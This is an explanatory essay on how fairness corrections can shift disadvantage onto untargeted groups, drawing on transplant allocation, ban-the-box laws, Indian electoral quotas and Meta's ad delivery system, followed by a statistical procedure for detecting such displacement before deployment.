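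The rules also can't help people who never join the waiting list. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed 439,455 people who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. Hospitals listed 20.7% of White patients and 20.5% of Black patients, but after adjustment for other differences, Black patients were 14% less likely than White patients to be listed. The raw shares are probably similar because Black patients tend to start dialysis younger, and younger patients are more likely to join the list.

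The ethnic gap in transplants received before dialysis widened slightly in the years after the change. Black and Hispanic candidates were already less likely to get a transplant at that stage, and credit for time on dialysis doesn't help candidates who haven't started it. Because this gap concerns ethnicity, which the change targeted, it resembles a conflict between two fairness criteria more than a disparity displaced onto another attribute.

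If the 2014 rule change moved a disparity to another attribute, that attribute is most likely age. Charnaya, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation*, found that children of every ethnic group waited longer after the change. Adults may have gained credit for years of dialysis that few children could match, but comparing waiting times before and after the change doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't show that the gap between children and adults widened, because that depends on how long adults waited too.

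*Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that extra deaths after the new rules took effect may have fallen disproportionately on middle-aged recipients. The rules gave priority to higher-risk patients, including those who joined the waiting list long after starting dialysis. The higher mortality could therefore reflect sicker people getting transplants rather than worse treatment of any age group.

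### The liver score and women

The United States offers livers to the sickest patients first, ranking patients by a score called MELD, which predicts who will die soon without a transplant. One of its inputs is creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same kidney function as a man but less creatinine, and therefore a lower score.

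In the original formula, creatinine contributes 9.57 × ln(creatinine) points. If a man has a level of 1.4 mg/dL and a woman with equally poor kidney function has 1.1, she gets 2.3 fewer points. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* cites a similar maximum underestimate, 2.4 points, for MELD-Na, a later version that also uses sodium.

MELD may itself have had the unforeseen effect of widening a gap between women and men. It ranked patients by medical need and ignored sex, but women's transplant rate went from 9% below men's before its introduction to 14% below afterwards, according to research cited in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says that MELD created disparities in access that had not existed before, but the 9% figure suggests that it enlarged an existing one.

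OPTN adopted a corrected score, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. It gives women 1.3 extra points, adds albumin, a blood protein, as an input, changes the weights of the other inputs and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. In the modelling behind it, the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men, so it was expected to improve predictions for both.

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* compared patients before and after MELD 3.0 was introduced and found that the sex gap in survival on the waiting list remained. The average probability of surviving 180 days was lower after the change for both men and women. If MELD 3.0 had simply moved livers from men to women, survival should have fallen for men and risen for women. The fall for both suggests that something else changed too, such as how sick people were when they joined the list, so it is weak evidence that MELD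 3.0 harmed anyone.

Men with scores just above those of women must lose some priority under the new formula, which was the intended trade-off. The limit on creatinine could also lower the priority of patients of either sex with severe kidney failure, because a level of 4.0 now counts the same as 3.0. Checking whether that happened would require results broken down by kidney function, since a comparison of men and women can't show it.

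Correcting the score may also miss part of the cause. In Germany, which also allocates livers by MELD, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that 23.9% of women and 24.3% of men had died or become too ill for a transplant within two years of listing. The shares were similar because the women still waiting were less likely to die at any given time than the men, but also less likely to get a liver. The study also linked women's deaths on the list to their height. Extra points don't change the fact that a small patient may not have room for a large donor's liver.

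## What happens when hiring, elections or advertising must be fair to one group?

The computer that ranks transplant candidates applies whatever rule OPTN gives it, but employers, political parties and advertisers can change their behaviour when a rule changes. A group may therefore lose out because of the rule itself or because of how others respond to it. Lawmakers can address the first problem by redesigning the rule, but the second may require them to regulate how people respond.

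### Hiding criminal records

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, named after the tick box for criminal convictions on job applications. The laws stop employers from asking about convictions until later in the hiring process. They aim to help people with criminal records, and because Black men are more likely to have a record, supporters also hoped to reduce racial gaps in employment.

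Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied each applicant's race and whether he had a criminal record, a gap in employment, or a GED (a certificate for people who did not finish high school) instead of a diploma.

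According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without one. Before the ban-the-box laws, white applicants to these employers received about 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. After the employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

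The likely explanation is that employers who can't see whether an applicant has a criminal record use race to guess. The table illustrates this with invented figures. An employer has 100 Black applicants, 40 of whom have a record, and 100 white applicants, 20 of whom have one.

| Callback rate | Record visible | Record hidden, accurate guess | Record hidden, exaggerated guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 12% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
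| Black, record | 4% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| White, no record | 12% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| White, record | 4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All Black applicants | 8.8% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| All white applicants | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

An employer who guesses accurately treats each man as an average member of his racial group. The overall gap stays at 1.6 points, but a gap opens between Black and white men with the same record. In the last column, the employer believes that 60% of Black applicants have a record, and Black men lose callbacks as a group.

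Agan and Starr compared otherwise similar applicants, so even accurate guesses would have widened the gap they measured. Two other results suggest that the guesses were exaggerated. The economics website EconoFact reports that Black men with records gained a little from the change while those without records lost more, the pattern in the last column. Employers also ignored the GED, which an employer making a careful statistical guess would have used because, according to J-PAL, it predicts a criminal record much better than race does.

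The experiment is a fairly clear case of displacement, if a criminal record counts as the targeted attribute. The employers' response caused most of the harm, although the law also stopped Black applicants without a record from showing that on the form. In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part I*, the law professor Noah Zatz argues that critics who blame the law are misplacing the blame. He may be right about who is responsible, but a legislature still has to predict what employers will do. It could also combine the law with stricter enforcement of the existing ban on racial discrimination.

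### Employment after the laws

An applicant who loses a callback may still find work elsewhere, so *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) looks at employment. States and cities adopted the laws at different times, so the paper compares employment changes in places that had just adopted one with changes in places that had not. It estimates that the laws lowered the employment rate of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Doleac and Hansen's working paper, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, also reports a fall of 2.3 points for young Hispanic men with little education.

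Some details fit the guessing explanation. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Doleac and Hansen report that the laws did more harm when unemployment was high, and that they reduced Hispanic men's employment everywhere except the West, where more of the population is Hispanic. Employers can avoid hiring from a whole ethnic group only if they have enough other applicants, which they lack when few people apply or most applicants are Hispanic.

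Later studies cast doubt on the size and existence of the effect. Doleac and Hansen's main data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in the list of laws and still found a similar effect in that survey. But it found no significant effect in the American Community Survey, whose much larger sample should make an effect of that size easier to detect. The paper could not fully explain the difference.

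Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, used the monthly survey but extended the period to 2019. For Black men aged 25 to 34 without a degree, they estimated a fall in employment of three to four points between 2004 and 2014, then a rise of two points between 2014 and 2019. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Such laws affect few employers, so they suspect that the fall was a statistical accident. A stronger job market after 2014 could also explain the change.

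Their own null result may partly reflect mistakes about which law applied to a person, since they could not always tell and such errors push estimates towards zero. The laws may also have had little effect because employers often ignored them. A study they cite found that 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016, even though it was illegal.

These results are compatible with the experiment, which measured callbacks from employers that had removed the question, whereas employment surveys cover everyone, including people whose employers aren't covered by the laws or don't follow them. So there is good evidence that hiding records can increase racial discrimination in callbacks, but weak evidence that it has reduced Black men's employment nationally.

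### Seats reserved for women

A quota can also affect groups it doesn't mention. In the model of colours and shapes described earlier, a quota for one attribute harmed the least represented subgroup. Researchers can test for such effects in real elections in India, which reserves many local government seats for women and rotates those seats almost at random. They can compare reserved and unreserved seats without worrying that places which favour women chose to have quotas.

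In *Competing Inequalities?*, Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra (2019) studied three elections to Delhi's 272-seat municipal council. Officials went down a list of constituencies and reserved every third one for women in 2007, and every second one in 2012 and 2017. Official records rarely give a candidate's caste (a hereditary social group), so the researchers worked it out from surnames and interviews. They left out seats reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the groups that Hindu society traditionally excluded.

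Upper castes and Sikhs won 61.0% of the unreserved seats and 68.7% of the seats reserved for women. (The paper's own table and regressions show this, though one sentence in the paper attributes these percentages to the other castes.) The table gives the percentage of winners who came from some of the groups. The "Other Backward Classes" are castes that the government considers disadvantaged, though less so than the Scheduled Castes.

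| | Unreserved seats | Reserved for women | Share of electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmins (upper caste) | 19.7% | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| Banias (upper caste) | 17.4% | 21.6% | 6.2% |
| Jats (treated as a backward class) | 17.1% | 12.9% | 4.2% |
| Gujjars (backward class) | 8.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Smaller backward classes | 0.6% | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Muslims | 7.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The main losers, Jats and Gujjars, are lower in the traditional hierarchy than Brahmins and Banias, but they already had several times as many seats as their numbers would suggest, so seats mostly passed from one overrepresented group to another. Muslims were underrepresented and lost ground, but that change was not statistically significant. An index of the difference between the winners' caste mix and the electorate's was only slightly higher in reserved seats (0.292, against 0.283). The quota therefore gave upper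 castes more seats but made the council only slightly less representative overall.

### Villages show the opposite

In *Identities and public policies*, Cassan and Vandewalle (2021) examined 270 elections for village council president across rural India. They counted Hindus as high caste if the government did not categorise their caste as disadvantaged.

| President | No reservation | Reserved for women |
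|---|---|---|
| High-caste men | 50.9% | 0% |
| Low-caste men | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| High-caste women | 3.7% | 30.8% |
| Low-caste women | 2.8% | 64.6% |

The men recorded in the last column are probably errors. Low castes make up 76% of households in the sample. Their share of presidents rose from 45% without a reservation for women to 69% with one, so the reservation also narrowed the gap by caste. After adjustment for district and election period, it reduced the chance of a high-caste president by 20 percentage points. Spending on public works also moved closer to what women and low castes said they wanted.

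Both studies attribute their results to which women are able to run. A quota for women reduces a caste's representation if that caste makes up a smaller share of potential female candidates than of potential male candidates, and increases it if the share is larger. In villages, high-caste families tend to restrict women's movements most, partly because they believe contact with lower castes is polluting. Low-caste women more often work outside the home. In Delhi, upper-caste women are more likely to have degrees and professional jobs, and Jat families are among those that most value keeping women at home.

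The Jats also help to separate the effect of attitudes from that of economic position. Jat women in Delhi are relatively prosperous and well educated, yet Jats lost seats under the quota. Grouping castes by women's economic position instead of their attitudes produced a smaller and statistically insignificant effect. This evidence is only suggestive, since it depends largely on one caste, and in the villages Cassan and Vandewalle could not separate attitudes from economic need.

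The studies also define high caste differently. Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra note that some villages would consider Jats upper caste. If Jats counted as upper caste in Delhi, the upper castes' share of seats would still be higher with a reservation (81.6%) than without one (78.1%). The gap would shrink from 7.7 points to 3.5, so the difference in definitions can explain only part of the disagreement.

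The quota itself caused the losses in Delhi by barring men in castes with few women ready to replace them. Some male politicians put forward a wife or other relative as a stand-in, which seems to have reduced the losses by keeping seats in the same caste. In reserved seats, 29.5% of candidates from castes with more traditional attitudes gave their occupation as housewife, compared with 14.6% of other candidates. Occupation is only a rough sign of a stand-in, because a housewife may be a serious candidate.

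### Minority women in other countries

In *Intersectionality, Quotas, and Minority Women's Political Representation Worldwide*, Hughes (2011) analysed more than 300 racial, ethnic and religious groups in 81 countries and concluded that existing quotas rarely challenge majority men's dominance of national legislatures. According to Lee and Karekurve-Ramachandra's summary of the results, quotas for women mainly helped majority women, and quotas for minorities mainly helped minority men.

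This doesn't show that quotas for women left minorities with fewer seats, because the women from the majority may have replaced men from the majority. Countries that adopt quotas also differ from those that don't, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Indian studies.

The Delhi result should therefore not be expected everywhere. Women make up a larger share of Black elected officials in the United States than of white ones, so the same reasoning predicts that an American quota for women would increase Black representation. Minority women may not benefit even when there are quotas for both women and minorities. *Intersections of exclusion*, a study of 17 countries with both quotas, found that minority women rarely gained, because the two quotas were seldom "nested". A nested quota reserves some of the minority's seats for women.

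### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses an algorithm to decide who sees each advertisement. Even if an advertiser wants to reach everyone, the algorithm may show the ad mostly to one group. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discrimination in housing ads by agreeing to build a Variance Reduction System. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreed measure and tests the system from outside the company.

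The measure compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all ads shown in the past 30 days to users who fit the advertiser's criteria. The delivery ratio is its share of the times Meta showed this particular ad. The "variance" is then:

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If women account for 55% of eligible views but 45% of the ad's views, then men account for 45% of eligible views and 55% of the ad's. The variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%, so one in ten of the ad's views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible split. Meta calculates a separate variance for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes, using the categories Black, Hispanic, white and other.

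The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay below each limit. For ads with at least 1,000 views, the targets are:

| Variance | Sex | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 91.7% of ads | 81.0% of ads |
| 5% or less | 84.5% of ads | 61.0% of ads |

Ads compete in an automatic auction for each chance to appear, and Meta meets the targets by raising or lowering an ad's bid depending on who would see it. The part of the system that sets whether the bid goes up or down doesn't receive the user's sex or race. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. Like the hiring model that favoured long hair, it could therefore shift ads towards people with other characteristics that correlate with sex or race.

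Meta could also meet the targets in ways that help few people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have equal views by sex. Each ad counts equally towards the target, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the views. Meta could in principle meet the 81% target for race while leaving those ads uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it does.

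### Fewer people at a higher price

To test the system, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of ads for products such as golf, hair care, university courses and insurance. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

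Without the system, the race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to test it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of its 18 pairs. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. Those ads were likely to be close to their own average, so the result shows that the system makes delivery more consistent but is weaker evidence that delivery matches the true benchmark.

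Because the budget was fixed, the number of people reached fell by an average of 9.82%, and so the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair-care ad, which otherwise went mostly to Black users and women, the system reached fewer people in both groups being compared, which is levelling down. Six small pairs are too few to show how often this happens to real housing ads.

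Here the way Meta carried out the rule caused the harm, even without a response from anyone else. The loss was also avoidable. Imana and colleagues ran another 36 comparisons in which they split the $20 equally between four separate ads, one each for Black men, white men, Black women and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, though, and the test included only two racial groups. The experiments also didn't test how advertisers would respond to higher prices. They might advertise less, which would reduce access further.

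Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, apparently with looser limits. The hair-care ad's audience was 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% without the system.

The measure covers only sex and estimated race, although US housing law also bans discrimination by religion, national origin, disability and family status. It also treats sex and race separately, so an ad that only Black men and white women saw could have zero variance on both, like the gerrymandered system described earlier. Meta's reports to its outside reviewer break down views only by sex and race, so they can't show whether correcting those two gaps has made housing ads less likely to reach disabled people or families with children.

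## How can displacement be detected before deployment?

To detect displacement before a corrected system affects anyone, a team has to decide in advance which untargeted groups to check, then measure how the correction changes their results. It could follow these steps:

1. List the attributes and intersectional subgroups that the correction does not target.
2. Decide how far each gap may widen before the team changes or abandons the correction.
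3. Fix the cut-off and the number of people the system will select.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same cases.
5. Fill in a cross-attribute table, which shows how a correction aimed at each attribute changes the gap in every attribute.
6. Search for harmed subgroups that nobody listed.
7. Test the new version in a simulation, then in a shadow run, in which it processes live cases but nobody acts on its output.

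### Choosing the groups

The team should check for displacement across the other characteristics that discrimination law protects, and across any characteristic that correlates with the targeted attribute or with the features the correction relies on. People affected by the system may also suggest groups that the developers would overlook.

*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting outsiders such as activists and journalists assemble their own sets of test cases. The system passes a test if it reaches a score fixed in advance, and some outsiders keep their cases secret so that the developer can't tune the system to pass. Secrecy is useful because developers who know which gaps a cross-attribute table covers could close those and widen others.

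The list grows quickly. Six attributes with two values each give 12 groups, 60 subgroups defined by two attributes and 64 defined by all six. Many standard measures also need adapting. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, compare 20 fairness measures and classify 14 as defined for a single attribute. (One of the 14 is the subgroup measure of Kearns and colleagues, who in fact designed it for many attributes.)

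### Running both versions on the same cases

A new version that flags more people can widen the gap between groups even if wrongful flags rise by the same proportion in each. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 8% of younger people and 12% of older people, and the new one raises both rates by 40%, to 11.2% and 16.8%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 5.6. The team should therefore compare the versions when both flag the same number of people, set by how many cases the organisation can handle. It should also test the exact cut-off it plans to use, on a realistic mix of cases.

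When the old and new versions of a system decide the same cases, only the decisions that differ can change a group's error rate. Suppose a benefits office has records of 1,000 parents and 1,000 other people whose applications were all in order, so every flag is a false positive. The old version flags 100 people in each group. The new version flags 40 parents who had been cleared and clears 10 who had been flagged. In the other group, it flags 20 who had been cleared and clears 30 who had been flagged. The false positive rate rises from 10% to 13% for parents and falls from 10% to 9% for the others, opening a gap of 4 percentage points.

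If a group has n people, of whom the new version flags b more and clears c, the standard error of the change in its rate is:

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

The standard error here is about 0.7 points for each group, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 6 points for the change in the gap. If the office had tested each version on a different sample of the same size, the interval would have been 0.2 to 7.8 points. Matching the precision of the first test would then have taken nearly four times as many people.

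Past cases have two weaknesses. The office usually knows the true outcome only for applications that someone investigated, and investigators may have chosen those applications unfairly. Future applicants may also differ from past ones, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that a system that passes a fairness test on one population may fail it on another.

### The cross-attribute table

Suppose the office tests three corrections on 3,920 past applications that were in order. These were split evenly by sex, between two age groups, and by whether the applicant was born abroad, but only 125 came from disabled people. Each correction changes 5% of decisions in every group. The table shows, with invented figures, how much each correction changes each gap in false positive rates, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

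| Correction aimed at | Gap by sex | Gap by origin | Gap by age | Gap by disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −4.1 (−5.5 to −2.7) | +0.2 (−1.2 to +1.6) | +3.6 (+2.2 to +5.0) | +0.9 (−3.1 to +4.9) |
| Origin | −0.6 (−2.0 to +0.8) | −5.0 (−6.4 to −3.6) | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7) | +0.5 (−3.5 to +4.5) |
| Age | +1.2 (−0.2 to +2.6) | +0.4 (−1.0 to +1.8) | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) | −1.0 (−5.0 to +3.0) |

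The table's diagonal shows whether each correction narrowed the gap it targeted, and positive numbers elsewhere suggest displacement. The team should keep each group's rates alongside the table and note any gap that has reversed direction, since a reversed gap can be smaller than the original but harm people the original did not.

Suppose the team decided beforehand that no gap may widen by more than 2 points. The correction for sex fails, because the whole interval for the change in the age gap is above 2 points. The result for the age correction is inconclusive, because its effect on the sex gap is not statistically significant but the true increase could be as large as 2.6 points. The correction for origin passes for sex and age, but there are too few disabled people to rule out an increase of 4.5 points in the disability gap.

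A stopping rule based only on statistically significant harm would have allowed the last two corrections. It would also favour teams with small samples, because testing very few people rarely produces a significant result. A safer rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit and specifies in advance whether an inconclusive result means collecting more data or abandoning the correction.

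Statistics can't determine how large an increase in another group's error rate is acceptable. If 10,000 older people submit valid applications each year, raising their false positive rate by 2 percentage points means 200 more needless investigations. Someone has to decide whether the benefit to the targeted group justifies those investigations, preferably before anyone knows which group will face them.

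### How many people a test needs

To tell two false positive rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the team needs about this many people in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For rates of 10% and 15%, n is 686. Only people whom the system should not flag count towards this number. If a subgroup makes up 2% of these people, the test needs about 34,300 of them in all.

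That total is for comparing the subgroup with another group of the same size. The team could instead compare the subgroup with everyone else, whose rate it can measure much more precisely. If the subgroup's rate is 15% and everyone else's is 10%, about 324 members of the subgroup are enough, or 16,200 people in all.

Running the corrected and uncorrected versions on the same people makes a change in a gap easier to detect, especially when the correction changes few decisions. If it changes 5% of decisions in each group, detecting a 2-point change in the gap takes about 1,960 people per group. Using a separate sample for each version would take about 7,060 people per group for each version, assuming rates near 10%.

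### Many comparisons and small subgroups

A team that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the fairness correction has no side effects. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. The sample needed to distinguish a 10% rate from a 15% rate then rises from 686 to about 1,300 per group.

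The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported results, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts its m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k results. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the others are all above 0.05. Under Bonferroni, the team reports only the first, because the threshold for every result is 0.005. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, it reports the first three, whose thresholds are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015.

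Both methods reduce false alarms but make real harm easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety check. One compromise is to treat every uncorrected result as a lead and retest it on new cases.

Small subgroups can also produce large gaps by chance. If the team divides 3,840 people into 64 subgroups of 60, and the true false positive rate is 10% in all of them, the highest observed rate will typically exceed the lowest by about 18 points. A table that reported only this gap would show a large disparity where none exists.

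Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each subgroup's estimate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w × subgroup rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s² is the variance that chance would produce in a subgroup of that size, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between subgroups, which the method estimates from all subgroups together. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and τ is 3 percentage points. If the system wrongly flags 8 people in a subgroup of 40, the observed rate is 20% but the pooled estimate is 12.9%. If it wrongly flags 800 in a subgroup of 4,000, the observed rate is also 20% but the pooled estimate is 19.8%.

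Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide the fact that a system treats a small subgroup much worse than the others. More elaborate pooling methods start from a prediction based on each person's sex, age and other attributes separately. These methods would at first make a system that accepts only Black men and white women look fair, because neither race nor sex alone predicts its decisions. The team should therefore publish the raw counts as well.

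### Searching for subgroups nobody listed

Testing fairness for each attribute separately can miss harm to people with a particular combination of attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in experiments published in 2019, common corrections, including reweighting, often satisfied fairness criteria for single attributes while treating intersectional subgroups very unequally.

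Kearns and colleagues designed an auditor that searches for such subgroups. It measures unfairness as a subgroup's size multiplied by the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate. Size here means the number of members the system should not flag, as a share of everyone in the data. In simplified form, the search works like this:

1. Keep only the people whom the system should not have flagged, and calculate their false positive rate, F.
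2. Give each of them a score of 1 − F if the system flagged them and −F if it did not.
3. Train a simple model, such as a linear regression, to predict these scores from protected attributes alone.
4. Take everyone with a positive predicted score as the candidate subgroup.
5. Add up the candidates' actual scores and divide by the number of people in the full data. The result equals the size of the subgroup multiplied by its gap.
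6. Report the subgroup if the result exceeds a limit set in advance.

Suppose a system screens 2,000 people, 1,000 of whom should not be flagged, and wrongly flags 100 of those 1,000. The false positive rate, F, is 10%, so each wrongly flagged person scores 0.9 and each of the other 900 scores −0.1. If the 1,000 include 50 young foreign-born women and the system wrongly flags 15 of them, the women's scores add up to 13.5 − 3.5 = 10. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.005, which is the women's share of everyone screened (2.5%) multiplied by the 20-point gap between their false positive rate (30%) and F.

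The auditor doesn't need to see the system's other inputs, so a company could allow an outside audit without revealing them. To look for displacement, the team could change the scores to 1 for each person whom only the new version wrongly flags, −1 for each person whom only the old version wrongly flagged and 0 for everyone else, then subtract the average. It would then search for groups that fared unusually badly under the correction. The team would still need each group's original rate of wrongful flags, because a group that the old version rarely flagged wrongly may simply have moved closer to the average.

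The search can fail because there are so many possible subgroups. For each attribute with two values, a subgroup can require one value, require the other, or ignore the attribute, so d such attributes give 3ᵈ subgroups. A computer can check them one by one for 10 attributes (59,049 subgroups) or 18 (about 387 million), but not for 40 (about 12 billion billion).

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no shortcut is efficient in every case. They show that auditing is equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance, a learning problem known to be hard. They treat the labels as a system's decisions. If the auditor finds a subgroup that the system selects unusually often, membership of that subgroup helps to predict the labels. An auditor that always worked quickly would therefore solve the learning problem quickly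 too.

This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often work well on real data without a guarantee that they will, and the researchers used regression successfully on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because anyone can check a subgroup that the auditor finds, while a search that finds none may have missed one.

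The measure also gives little weight to small groups. Suppose a system wrongly flags every member of a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population, while the overall rate of wrongful flags is 10%. The subgroup's gap is 90 points, but it scores only 0.09 points on the measure. A subgroup that makes up 10% of the population with a gap of only one point scores 0.1, so an auditor would rank the smaller gap as the worse problem. A team that cares about severe harm to a few people needs a separate check for it.

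Searching more subgroups also produces more false alarms. With 59,049 subgroups and no real unfairness, about 2,950 would look unfair at the 5% significance level. To check for false alarms, the team can search half of its cases for unfair subgroups and test those subgroups on the other half. Kearns and colleagues criticise bias scan, an earlier method, for considering all possible subgroups, which makes it prone to finding patterns in noise. They limit the search to subgroups that simple rules can describe.

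Reading individual cases may reveal groups that no recorded attribute describes. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) re-scores each applicant as if they belonged to the advantaged group and lists the decisions that change. On census data, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. This comparison is biased towards the method, because Barach counts applicants as harmed only if the re-scoring changes their result. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor has not listed. But a team could apply the same idea to displacement by listing the decisions that its correction reversed and reading a sample. It might notice, for example, that many of the newly flagged people have children.

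### Simulations and shadow runs

Comparing two versions on past cases treats each decision separately, so the team also needs a simulation when people compete for places or respond to one another. In the truck routing study, for example, a simulation showed that cars moved onto the roads that trucks had left. The team should first simulate the old rules and check that the results match what happened. It should then vary its assumptions, such as how often caseworkers follow the model's advice.

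A simulation includes only the behaviour that someone thought to build in. The lung simulation, for example, left out surgeons' refusal of incompatible organs. A simulation of ban-the-box laws would have missed the increase in racial discrimination unless its designers had anticipated that employers would guess who had a criminal record.

A shadow run can reveal changes in the population, because the new version processes current applications. It can also expose missing data and an unworkable number of flags. The team should run both versions, since otherwise it can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of new applicants.

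Finding out which flags were wrong takes the most work. If the team measures the false positive share, it needs to check only the cases on which the two versions disagree, because the others cancel out in the comparison. If the versions disagree on 80 of 1,600 applications, staff check only those 80. To measure false positive rates, they must also check a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many people in each group have nothing wrong with their applications. The checkers should not know which version flagged a case, and they should use documents the organisation already holds so that the test doesn't burden applicants.

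The team should also decide when it will look at the results. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of cases gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The team can either use stricter thresholds designed for repeated looks or wait to test until it reaches the planned sample size.

A shadow run can't show how people will respond to the new version, because its outputs don't affect them. Applicants have no reason to change what they write on a form, and caseworkers can't come to rely on flags they never see. Detecting these responses requires a limited live trial, preferably one that randomly assigns cases to the old or new version. The trial should come after all other tests, because any displacement it causes could harm the people involved.

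### What the procedure would have caught in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested the reweighted Smart Check model on past applications, but did not include parenthood among the attributes it checked. A cross-attribute table with a column for parents, built from data the city already had, would have shown that the gap in false positive rates between parents and non-parents had widened. Nobody has published the size of the increase, so it is unknown whether it would have broken a stopping rule. By adding rows for subgroups, the city could also have tested the warning that reweighting might leave the model unfair to migrant women.

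The same table would not have predicted the pilot's bias against women, because reweighting hardly changed the gap between men and women on past applications. A shadow run could have revealed that bias before the model affected anyone, along with the reversed nationality bias and the excess flags.

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the rates were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, a shadow run would need about 3,200 applicants of each sex to detect the difference with 80% power. If they were 20% and 24.4%, it would need about 1,400 of each. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 people in total, so at the same pace the shadow run would have had to last between five months and more than a year.

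A stopping rule would have required the alderman and the team to agree in advance on how much bias was too much. That might also have prevented the disagreement at the end, when the alderman considered the bias disqualifying and some of the team wanted to continue.

### The groups that the law makes auditors examine

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the city's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

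*The Rules of the City of New York* require auditors of tools that select candidates to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the rules don't require it for age or disability.

In the rules' example, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.979. Differences are much larger among the combined groups, where the ratio is as low as 0.789 for Native American women. That is below 0.8, the usual American threshold for suspecting discrimination. But the example includes only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would raise their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations, which would remove three of the 14 combined groups here.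 The audit must still report each excluded group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for excluding it.

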